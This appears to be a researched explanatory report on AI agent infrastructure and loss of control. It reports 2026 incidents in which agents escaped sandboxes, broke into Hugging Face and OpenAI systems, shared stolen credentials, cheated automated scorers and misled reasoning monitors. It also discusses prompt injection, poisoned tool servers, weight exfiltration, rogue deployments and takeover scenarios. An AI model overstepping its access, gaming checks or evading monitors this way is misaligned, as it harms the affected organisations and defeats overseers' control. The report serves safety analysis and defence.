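# Compromised Agent Infrastructure as a Route to Loss of Control of AI

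## What AI agents run on, and what loss of control means

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out, as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) explains. An agent opens files, runs programs and sends messages itself. To do this, it needs passwords, connections to other software, add-ons from public stores and a computer to work on. Together, these make up agent infrastructure.

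Loss of control means, roughly, that an AI system is acting outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Early work focused mainly on how capable a system would have to be for this to happen. For agents, the security of their infrastructure matters too. If a tool or password is badly protected, a model with aims its developers did not intend might use the weakness to copy itself, get money and computing power, or keep running after people have tried to stop it. In 2026, agents from several developers entered systems without permission, but people disagree about how far those incidents point toward loss of control.

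Security agencies already warn about insecure agent infrastructure and misaligned agents together. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the dangers it lists include agents with too many privileges, insecure third-party tools, goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour.

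### One agent and what it can reach

Suppose a company that sells train tickets online asks a coding agent to find out why its payment page fails for some customers and to fix the problem. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The sandbox holds little besides a copy of the website's code, so the agent gets anything else it needs through connections to other systems.

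One of these is a token for the company's code repository. A token is a credential, like a password, that lets whoever holds it use a system. The person who issues the token decides how much access it gives. A careful engineer can limit it to a single project and have it expire that evening, but one in a hurry might lend the agent his own token, which lets it change every project the company has and publish the result to the live website.

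The agent also needs customer complaints and payment records, which it gets through a tool server, a program that offers an agent actions or data. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes its three components. The host is the application the user sees, which runs the session and enforces permissions; the client, inside the host, passes requests to the server; and the server provides access to the outside system, here the ticket company's database. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the protocol's documentation, calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model picks which tool to use and when. The database password stays with the server and the agent never sees it, but the agent can still get any data the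 server will fetch.

Errico and colleagues, who work at companies that sell security and compliance products, point out that the protocol specifies how the parties communicate but leaves access control to whoever installs it. They cite a count by the security firm Knostic of more than 1,800 tool servers on the public internet without authentication enabled.

Halfway through the job, the agent finds that it lacks a library for reading the payment provider's records and downloads one from a public package store. Packages, skills and other add-ons that give an agent new abilities are called plug-ins. The downloaded code runs inside the sandbox with the same access as the agent, so the company is now trusting a stranger's program with its token. According to TechInformed, the guidance from CISA and its partners includes "dynamically loaded packages" among the outside parts that buyers should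 watch. Stores differ in how much they check. Errico and colleagues found that the MCP registry requires anyone listing a tool server to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain, but doesn't require anyone to review the code.

The model itself runs on the AI developer's servers, and the agent in the sandbox sends it text and receives text back. So even an agent that broke out of the sandbox and took over all of the ticket company's systems would be no closer to obtaining the file that makes up the model. But an agent working inside the AI developer may do its research on a computer that holds that file.

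### Three meanings of "compromised"

Reports of agents gone wrong use the word "compromised" for events that have little in common. It helps to give each its own name.

Hijacking is when a person takes over an agent. One method is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to make it serve someone else. For example, a fraudster files a complaint with the ticket company that contains hidden instructions, and the agent carries them out. An attacker can also publish a poisoned plug-in or tool server. Errico and colleagues report that an unofficial tool server for the email service Postmark secretly gave an attacker a copy of every message its users sent. The model may be well behaved in such cases. In the terms of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), this is misuse, where a human supplies the bad intention, rather than misalignment, where the system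 itself pursues something people did not want.

Overreach is when an agent misuses access that someone gave it. For example, an agent trying to reproduce a payment fault might copy ten thousand customers' card records into a log file that half the company can read, even though every request it makes is valid. Errico and colleagues call this the inadvertent adversary. They stress that the agent causes the damage by pursuing its task while the system works as designed, with no software bug or wrong setting involved.

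A break-in is when an agent enters a system nobody gave it access to. For example, an agent might find an administrator's password in an old file and use it to log in to the payment server. This takes no skill, but it is a break-in because the agent had no permission. Errico and colleagues, writing before the incidents of 2026, have two headings for hijacking, one for overreach and none for break-ins. They come closest when they mention agents that keep trying other ways to perform a blocked operation.

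The three problems need different remedies. Vetting plug-ins helps against hijacking, and access tokens with narrower permissions help against overreach, while preventing a break-in requires isolation that the agent itself can't get through. The problems can also overlap, because a hole that a human attacker has made in a tool server stays open to any agent that connects later.

### What counts as loss of control

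Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. They then focused on two that came out of broad consultations. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These definitions cover different incidents. In one case, a coding system wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition covers this because the users failed to direct the system reliably, but the Safety Report's does not because they easily regained control.

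*The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control more broadly still. An agent loses control if, at any step *t*, three conditions hold: the action *a*<sub>t</sub> is outside the set the operator has authorised in the current state *s*<sub>t</sub>; the action changes something observable in the outside world; and no safeguard interrupts the change. Anyone with the logs can apply this definition without guessing at the agent's intentions. It also counts the card records in the log file as a loss of control if the operator had forbidden copying them. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". Much of the disagreement over the 2026 incidents is about what the term means, so people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree on whether control was lost.

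It is clearer to sort incidents into three degrees by how far they went. In a contained breach, an agent does something unauthorised, and people discover it and stop it by ordinary means such as cancelling the token. A rogue deployment goes further. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by an independent evaluator of AI models, uses the term for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The serious case is a rogue deployment that lasts, because nobody notices it or because it survives attempts to remove it. In the third degree, people cannot regain control at all, or can do so only at enormous cost. Only this degree clearly meets the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. A lasting rogue deployment might reach it or might end before then.

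An agent runs "without human knowledge" only if nobody knows about it. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Token Security, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their IT environments. Presumably employees set up most of these agents without telling the IT department. Those employees know about the agents and can switch them off, so they are a management problem and not a rogue deployment.

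Stix and colleagues' scale does not quite match these degrees. It runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, and it places scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control falls at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, and strict loss of control means events such as human extinction. They acknowledge that they had to use the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. An agent that ran undetected for a year but caused no economic damage would therefore score near zero on persistence, although this is the sort of case at issue here.

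All of this concerns active loss of control, where a system works around or against human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses this term, following the Safety Report. Leaky tool servers have little to do with the passive form, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them in practice.

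### Weights, resources and persistence

Three gains would carry an agent from a contained breach towards something worse.

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer can turn the model off as long as no one else has a copy of the weights. If the weights are exfiltrated, meaning moved out of the place where they are meant to stay, the developer loses that ability, and the new holder can also retrain the model to remove its safety training.

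"Resources" means money and computing power. A leading model needs many specialised chips to run, so stolen weights can't be used until someone pays for those chips or takes them.

Persistence means keeping access, or keeping a process running, after the task should have ended or defenders have acted. Without it, an agent can use the other two gains only until somebody looks at the logs. A model that made all three gains unaided, setting up working copies of itself on other machines, would have achieved autonomous replication.

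Uuk and colleagues restate the standard argument for why a model would seek any of this, known as instrumental convergence. According to this argument, a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because those things help with almost any goal. The argument depends on how goal-directed the system is. An agent whose only goal is a working payment page might use extra computing power that day, but it would have very little reason to keep itself running for another year. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of loss of control. Their two studies on autonomous replication reached opposite conclusions. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, though, and are much less capable than those in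 use now.

### Inside the developer's systems or outside them

*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy models, defines a rogue deployment slightly differently from METR, as any running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. This includes copies run by thieves or disloyal staff. Rogue deployments matter because they let a model act without being monitored. A model that is not vastly smarter than people would need to take many actions to cause a catastrophe, and monitoring could catch each one. But starting a copy that the developer does not monitor may take only a few actions.

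Such a copy can run on hardware outside the developer's control or inside the developer's own data centre. To run outside, the model's weights must first leave the data centre. Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about stopping this, because weights are large and a cap on outgoing data would make the theft conspicuous. Once the weights are out, however, nobody may know where the copies are. A copy inside the data centre uses chips that were there for some other purpose, and no weights have to leave. This is harder to prevent but easier to end, because a developer that notices the copy knows where it is and can, at worst, shut down the whole data centre. Redwood Research thinks the inside case might be the bigger problem, mostly because it expects simple measures to keep the weights from getting out.

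The ticket company's agent fits neither description. If it hid a process on the company's machines and kept it running for months, it would persist only in a limited sense. The model's weights would still be on the AI developer's servers, so the process would have to send every request there, and the developer could stop it by closing the account.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

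A model's capability is what it can do when told to, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Developers often measure capability with cyber evaluations, which test hacking skill. The model typically has to find a hidden "flag" in a practice system, usually with some safeguards switched off. A high score shows that the model could break into a payment server, but not whether it would do so while repairing a web page. METR similarly sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Agent infrastructure mostly affects opportunity, but it also affects means, because a badly maintained system takes less skill to break into. METR concluded that in February and March 2026, agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments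 to grow substantially within months.

Motive is the least clear of the three, and the two competing explanations are reward hacking and scheming. Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, as when the coding agent deletes the test that the payment page keeps failing. It is common, and METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces this to training that rewards models for convincing people that they have solved a problem. Scheming is a model secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Uuk and colleagues found a number of laboratory demonstrations of strategic deception, but also real doubt about whether the models were pursuing a goal or matching a pattern set up by the artificial prompts.

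A single act seldom shows whether an agent is reward hacking or scheming. An agent that uses the administrator's password may only want the tests to pass, or it may want the access itself. What the agent does afterwards is better evidence, because a reward hacker has no reason to keep using the access once it has its score, whereas a schemer has reason to keep the access and hide it. Reward hacking can still do harm. An agent could seize extra computing power just to finish a very hard task, which 80,000 Hours gives as a motive for a rogue deployment.

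There are three competing views of the 2026 incidents. The first is that weak agent infrastructure is already a route to loss of control. The second is that the incidents were ordinary security failures with standard remedies. The third is that human attackers, who use agents as tools or target them, are the more immediate danger. These views differ on five questions: whether agents break into systems without being told to; whether models aim to escape or only to finish the task; whether a model could take its own weights and run copies elsewhere; whether a model outside its developer's control could pay for computing and stay running; and whether defenders would notice and remove it in time.

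## The view that weak agent infrastructure is already a route to loss of control

People who hold this view rely heavily on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario, though the immediate damage was limited. OpenAI eventually regained control by shutting the agents down. Proponents of this view worry that similar weaknesses would let a more capable group of agents stay in the systems they break into.

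Put together from several people's statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Agents have, or can get, access comparable to that of a company's staff.
2. Capable agents find flaws in the systems around them and reuse credentials they come across.
3. Extra access and computing power help with almost any goal, so agents have a reason to take them.
4. Agents make a very large number of attempts.
5. So sooner or later, some agents will set up a rogue deployment that nobody removes.

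### Getting the access of an employee

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, was one of three outside investigators who studied the incident. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, she said that AI companies are handing their research over to AI systems as fast as possible. An agent that does a researcher's job needs much of a researcher's access, including permission to start jobs on the company's chips.

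The agents in the July test began with far less access. OpenAI meant each of them to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection, but let them use an internal service for downloading software packages, and they got out through it. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that they combined several flaws, one of them previously unknown, and reached Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" at OpenAI itself, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The incident shows that a little access can be enough when the surrounding systems are weak, though we can learn little from it about how much access companies choose to give their agents.

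Other developers share OpenAI's problem. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) mentions agents from Meta and Moonshot AI that broke out of containment. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site during a UK government evaluation and broke into the software maintainer's email account. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" and that the right response was to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to Anthropic.

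### Why access helps with almost any goal

Agents would seek more access because of instrumental convergence, an argument that long predates today's agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built to play chess. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself. These actions would let it keep playing and give it more computing power, which would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), held that intelligent agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

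A simple inequality shows why this requires no wish for freedom. Suppose an agent expects to complete its task with probability *p* using what it has, and with probability *q* if it takes extra access. Let *V* be how much it values completing the task, and *c* what it expects to lose by taking the access, for instance because someone might stop it. The agent expects to gain from taking the access whenever (*q* − *p*)*V* > *c*. The inequality depends on how much the agent values the goal, not on what the goal is, so it applies equally to curing a disease and getting a high test score.

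If the task is impossible, *p* is zero and the agent has no honest chance of success to lose. Cotra says the people who built the hacking test estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible by accident. She adds that the agents' training had made them very persistent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* similarly attributes the break-in to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The agents' reasoning also supports this explanation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another of the investigators, reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Others wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Cotra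 saw "a lot of signs of instrumental convergence" in the agents' interest in resources that would help many of their projects at once.

The argument is weaker for tasks that end, like the payment-page repair. But an agent with an impossible task never finishes, and the July agents also worked for one another. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, so a project could outlast any agent that worked on it. Cotra thinks such a group would have a strong incentive to start new agents, free of the original agents' budgets and monitoring, solely to help the others cheat. The new agents would be a rogue deployment created only to raise test scores. This step is still conjecture, because the investigators believe the agents they studied lacked permission to start others.

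### Counting the attempts

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the July test. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 of them used an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a separate case, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a German website over six weeks.

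With numbers like these, even a very unlikely event can become likely to happen at least once. If each attempt has a chance *r* of producing a lasting rogue deployment, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *r* were one in 10,000, 10,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 30,000 would give 95%. Nobody knows the value of *r*, and it changes whenever a developer fixes a flaw or releases a better model.

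The attempts are not independent, either. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, said that agents built on the same model and given the same prompt are "like one guy, really". If they all fail for the same reason, 10,000 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. But if agents share what they learn, only one of them needs to find a way through. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a developer will lose if it allows unlimited attempts by agents that can share their successes. The outcome depends largely on whether the developer closes the hole before the other agents learn about it.

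Removing the agents may also be hard. Patel cites Hugging Face's report that the agents had set up self-restarting processes on 11 machines, so the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, that a far more capable system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble. None of the 2026 agents came close to doing that.

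### How strongly people hold the view

OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That condition leaves open the possibility that better safeguards would be enough. In its technical report, OpenAI treats the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

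Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for thinking the problem is "mostly prosaic". He thinks the combination arose because each part helped to cause the others. He agrees that OpenAI needs the better monitoring and extra training it has promised, but thinks these mainly address the particular behaviours that went wrong this time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports researchers saying that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book on extinction risk from AI, goes further, saying in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) that the warning was "to not make them smarter".

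In late August, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route in which agents first take over the AI company. She was judging how far agents had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness since the reward hacks known six months earlier, not giving the probability of a takeover. She expected agents to be capable of a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within another six months, or by about the end of February 2027, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

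Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that such a deployment might already be possible, but that she lacked the expertise and visibility to say. She added that a dramatic improvement in security would change her forecast. She considers it an important mitigating fact that the agents hardly thought about humans. The ones that gained administrator access at OpenAI were so conspicuous that the company soon shut them down. She suspects that the agents would have been more careful if they had expected a human to check their work, since they went to great lengths to fool the automated scorer. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these agents.

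Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He said that the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. By November he was more worried. He said that the risk of takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying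 to stop the US military.

These figures are only partly about agent infrastructure. Christiano's main fear is that AI systems will soon automate AI research and quickly produce systems far more capable than people, which no one yet knows how to control. He also thinks that training agents to maximize reward may lead them to seek power and resources. Weak security makes this worse because if a developer delayed a dangerous system, someone might steal it. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to stop work on better algorithms now, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Someone could accept all of his numbers and still think that insecure tool servers contribute very little to the risk.

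### Outside machines or the developer's own

Those who do think infrastructure is central disagree about which infrastructure. Patel worries about computers in the outside world. He doubts that they are all better protected than Hugging Face's servers were, and he imagines agents keeping enough backups on poorly secured machines to survive being caught on any one of them. Cotra agrees that agents might want this, but adds that they wouldn't necessarily need their own weights, since they could run a freely available model elsewhere and instruct it to help them. That model might be less capable than the agents, but they wouldn't have to move a very large file unnoticed.

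Cotra is more concerned about the developer's own research systems, where the weights and the chips already are. In her scenario, between 100 and 10,000 rogue agents use a share of the computing power too small to attract attention. The company trains new models every few weeks, and the rogue agents try to recruit each one or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. The company is also giving more of its work to AI, so the group becomes more capable using the company's own resources. The scenario resembles Redwood Research's earlier argument that a deployment inside the developer may be the bigger problem, but it weakens the claim that the developer can always shut down the data centre. The developer would first have to know that something was wrong, and the rogue agents might by then control the systems meant to detect them.

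It is not publicly known whether anything like this began in July. Patel wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI, or even having exfiltrated their own weights, after 12 July. He doubted that either had happened, because he would expect the consequences to be obvious by now. METR (2026) and Redwood Research did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's systems, so their investigation can't rule out either possibility.

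### What would count against the view

A full outside examination of OpenAI's research systems would do the most to clarify the July incident. If it found that no agent had left anything running and that no weights had been moved, that would mean the agents had administrator access but failed to use it to achieve anything lasting. This would be evidence only about those agents, because they were conspicuous and showed little tendency to hide from people.

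Researchers could test whether agents seek resources for their own projects by giving them impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment, along with an easy but forbidden way to start more agents. If the agents rarely used it, or stopped the extra agents when their own runs ended, the argument from instrumental convergence would look much weaker for models of this kind. Cotra says the investigators could not rerun the July test under different conditions because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved.

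The view would also be less plausible if break-ins became rare as models grew more capable, simply because developers had narrowed credentials and isolated their sandboxes properly. Cotra's forecast provides an earlier test, but the absence of a known rogue deployment at the end of February 2027 would be weak evidence by itself, because a successful one would be hidden. It would be stronger evidence if developers had regularly planted harmless rogue processes in their own systems and their security teams had found nearly all of them.

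## The view that the incidents are ordinary security failures

Many security specialists attribute the same incidents to mistakes that their profession has been correcting for decades. They say companies and testers asked models to hack, turned off the filters that normally prevent it, and left a way onto the internet. In their view, the remedies are also familiar, such as sealing the test environment properly and handing out fewer credentials.

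Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, says that basic engineering practice could have "perfectly prevented" the break-in at Hugging Face. She thinks talk of rogue machines benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models sound unstoppable.

### What the testers left open

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, as did four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models and one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In each case the testers had switched off the filters that stop released models from hacking, so that they could measure how well the models hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of actions that its products have. OpenAI later ran the same evaluation with ChatGPT's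 usual software and instructions, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic closely studied three of its incidents and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked them.

At two of the three organisations, agents could access the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. AISI deliberately gave its agents access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took action against real people or organisations.

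OpenAI tried to keep its agents offline but let them all use one package server. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators note that this server does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents in different sandboxes could see traces of one another. The Week's *Rogue AI* quotes a TechCrunch journalist who blamed the breach on a "very human mistake": an environment meant to be isolated was running outside software that wasn't fully secure. OpenAI has since required this kind of research work to run in small virtual machines, each with its own operating-system kernel. Ordinary containers share the host machine's kernel, and The Stack explains that a flaw there could expose the whole machine.

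Credentials were also poorly protected. OpenAI had given many research jobs the same credential for the package server. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. Agents also used a program that a customer of Modal, an AI infrastructure company, had left open to the internet, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The Claude models got into companies' systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. On 19 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a publicly known flaw that an update would presumably have fixed.

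The design of the tasks made the incidents more likely. Many of OpenAI's tasks were accidentally impossible, and a mistake in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe that their tasks had no permitted solution. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden flag. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. A Claude model that had trouble reaching the fictional company attacked the real one instead and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

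Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to take precautions that need no research breakthrough: checking before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirming that each task can be solved, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring the test as it runs.

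Ordinary caution also limited the damage at AISI. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code that an agent had submitted, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI finds this less reassuring than the security specialists do. It says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

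### Genie behaviour and old techniques

The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls the Hugging Face incident "a major security failure". In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he describes what the agents did as "genie behavior", meaning that they do what you ask in ways you don't expect or want. For example, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) note that a friend you send for coffee won't grab a stranger's cup, although you never ruled that out. They propose measuring how far an AI system falls short of this kind of understanding.

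On this account, an agent can do serious harm without any aim of its own. When AISI published the prompt it had used, Schneier judged in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI's explanation partly supports him. AISI said it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

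The genie account fits the OpenAI agents less well. Schneier wrote in July that the model had stolen the answers because it "didn't understand the difference" between stealing them and solving the problem. The outside investigators reported in August that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. A clearer prompt might still have discouraged them, but they were not simply confused about what OpenAI wanted.

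Ross McKerchar of Sophos puts more weight on the defences. Sophos sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that good defences work. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar calls the Hugging Face incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". The agents exploited flaws, stole credentials and used them to move further in, as human intruders have always done, so he thinks three old practices still work: blocking whole techniques instead of racing to patch single flaws, guarding logins closely, and cutting the number of paths between a sensitive system and the internet. The last is his answer to previously unknown flaws like the one in OpenAI's package server, because defenders can't patch a flaw they don't know about but can reduce the number of places where it would matter.

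McKerchar also points out that the attack was conspicuous and that existing defences caught it, although OpenAI was slow to connect its own alerts to it. He thinks agents will find stealth difficult to learn, because they have few public examples to train on and training on coding tasks does not reward them for avoiding detection. The second reason looks doubtful, since the July agents worked hard to hide their cheating from an automated scorer. After Anthropic disclosed its incidents, McKerchar held to his position in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, writing that controls which stop a human intruder also stop an AI one.

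Some people who regard the incidents as accidents don't think good practice would have prevented them. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published by the think tank FAI, draws on Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that complex systems will have accidents even under flawless management. It compares the Hugging Face incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread to about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm led to the founding of a computer emergency response team, but an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. FAI wants something similar for AI agents and doubts that there are two decades to build it. If FAI is right, Khlaaf's "perfectly" is too strong, and companies should prepare for breaches as well as try to prevent them.

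### How many things have to go wrong

People who hold this view also doubt that a break-in would lead to anything lasting. In May, the safety group Palisade Research reported that models had hacked into other computers and set up working copies of themselves. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, thought this was probably a first but was not alarmed. He said the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the results might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, also reports him saying that malware has been copying itself for decades. A language model is much bigger than typical malware, and O'Reilly pointed out how much "noise" it would make by sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every hop.

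The website The Slop points out that real networks typically have monitoring tools, intrusion detection and stronger defences than the test machines did. Palisade also told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The article also notes that success rates rose steeply within a year, so judgements about how hard replication is may soon be outdated.

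This view rests on the number of steps an agent must complete to replicate autonomously. RepliBench, a set of tests from AISI, divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and remaining on those machines. An agent in a sandbox must first escape it, which adds a fifth step. The July agents managed that escape. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights never left OpenAI's computers, though METR and Redwood Research did not examine the final days.

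The following example is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. Suppose that an agent has a 30% chance of completing each step once it has completed the one before. The chance that a single attempt gets all the way through is

0.3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%.

That is about one attempt in 400. Someone who thinks each step is quite likely to fail can think the whole chain is very unlikely to succeed without believing that any one defence is very good.

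With 1,000 independent attempts, though, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

But suppose that one of the five steps is a barrier that all the agents share, such as a limit on how much data can leave the data centre. Either the limit has a hole that these agents could find or it doesn't, and the answer is the same for all of them. If the chance of a hole is 30%, the total becomes

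0.3 × [1 − (1 − 0.3<sup>4</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup>] ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

Even a million attempts would not raise the chance of success above 30%, because in the other 70% of cases every attempt fails at the same place.

A company gains far more from strengthening the shared barrier than from strengthening one of the other steps, provided that the barrier holds. Reducing the chance of a hole in the barrier from 30% to 3% lowers the total to about 3%, however many attempts the agents make. The same improvement to one of the other steps leaves a total of about 17% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 30% after 10,000. This is because a defence that stops most attempts is likely to fail eventually if many agents keep trying, whereas the shared barrier either stops all of them or none.

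The July agents made the chain easier to complete by dividing it up. One agent would find a credential and post it, and others would continue from there. If agents keep and share each success, the group needs each step to work only once. In the five-step example with no shared barrier, ten independent tries at each step, or 50 in all, would give an 87% chance of completing the chain. A shared barrier would still keep that chance below 30%.

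A barrier may not stay closed. OpenAI's package server was meant to be a barrier, but on 5 July the company found that agents had gained administrator access to it. It blocked the routes it knew about by the next day and resumed testing on 7 July. From 8 July, agents were getting through again using a different, previously unknown flaw. A fixed 30% chance of failure understates the risk for a barrier like this, because agents that keep searching may eventually find whatever holes there are. The figure also covers only one company. If five developers each depended on a separate barrier with a 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 83%.

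So the argument works best for barriers that agents can't probe, such as having no network connection. Where agents need some connection, OpenAI recommends overlapping, independent controls, so that agents must defeat all of them at once. That independence is hard to achieve. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed its most serious incident. The reasoning persuaded the monitors that the model's surroundings were simulated, so they would have failed along with the judgement they were supposed to check.

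### Should a safe model need a sandbox?

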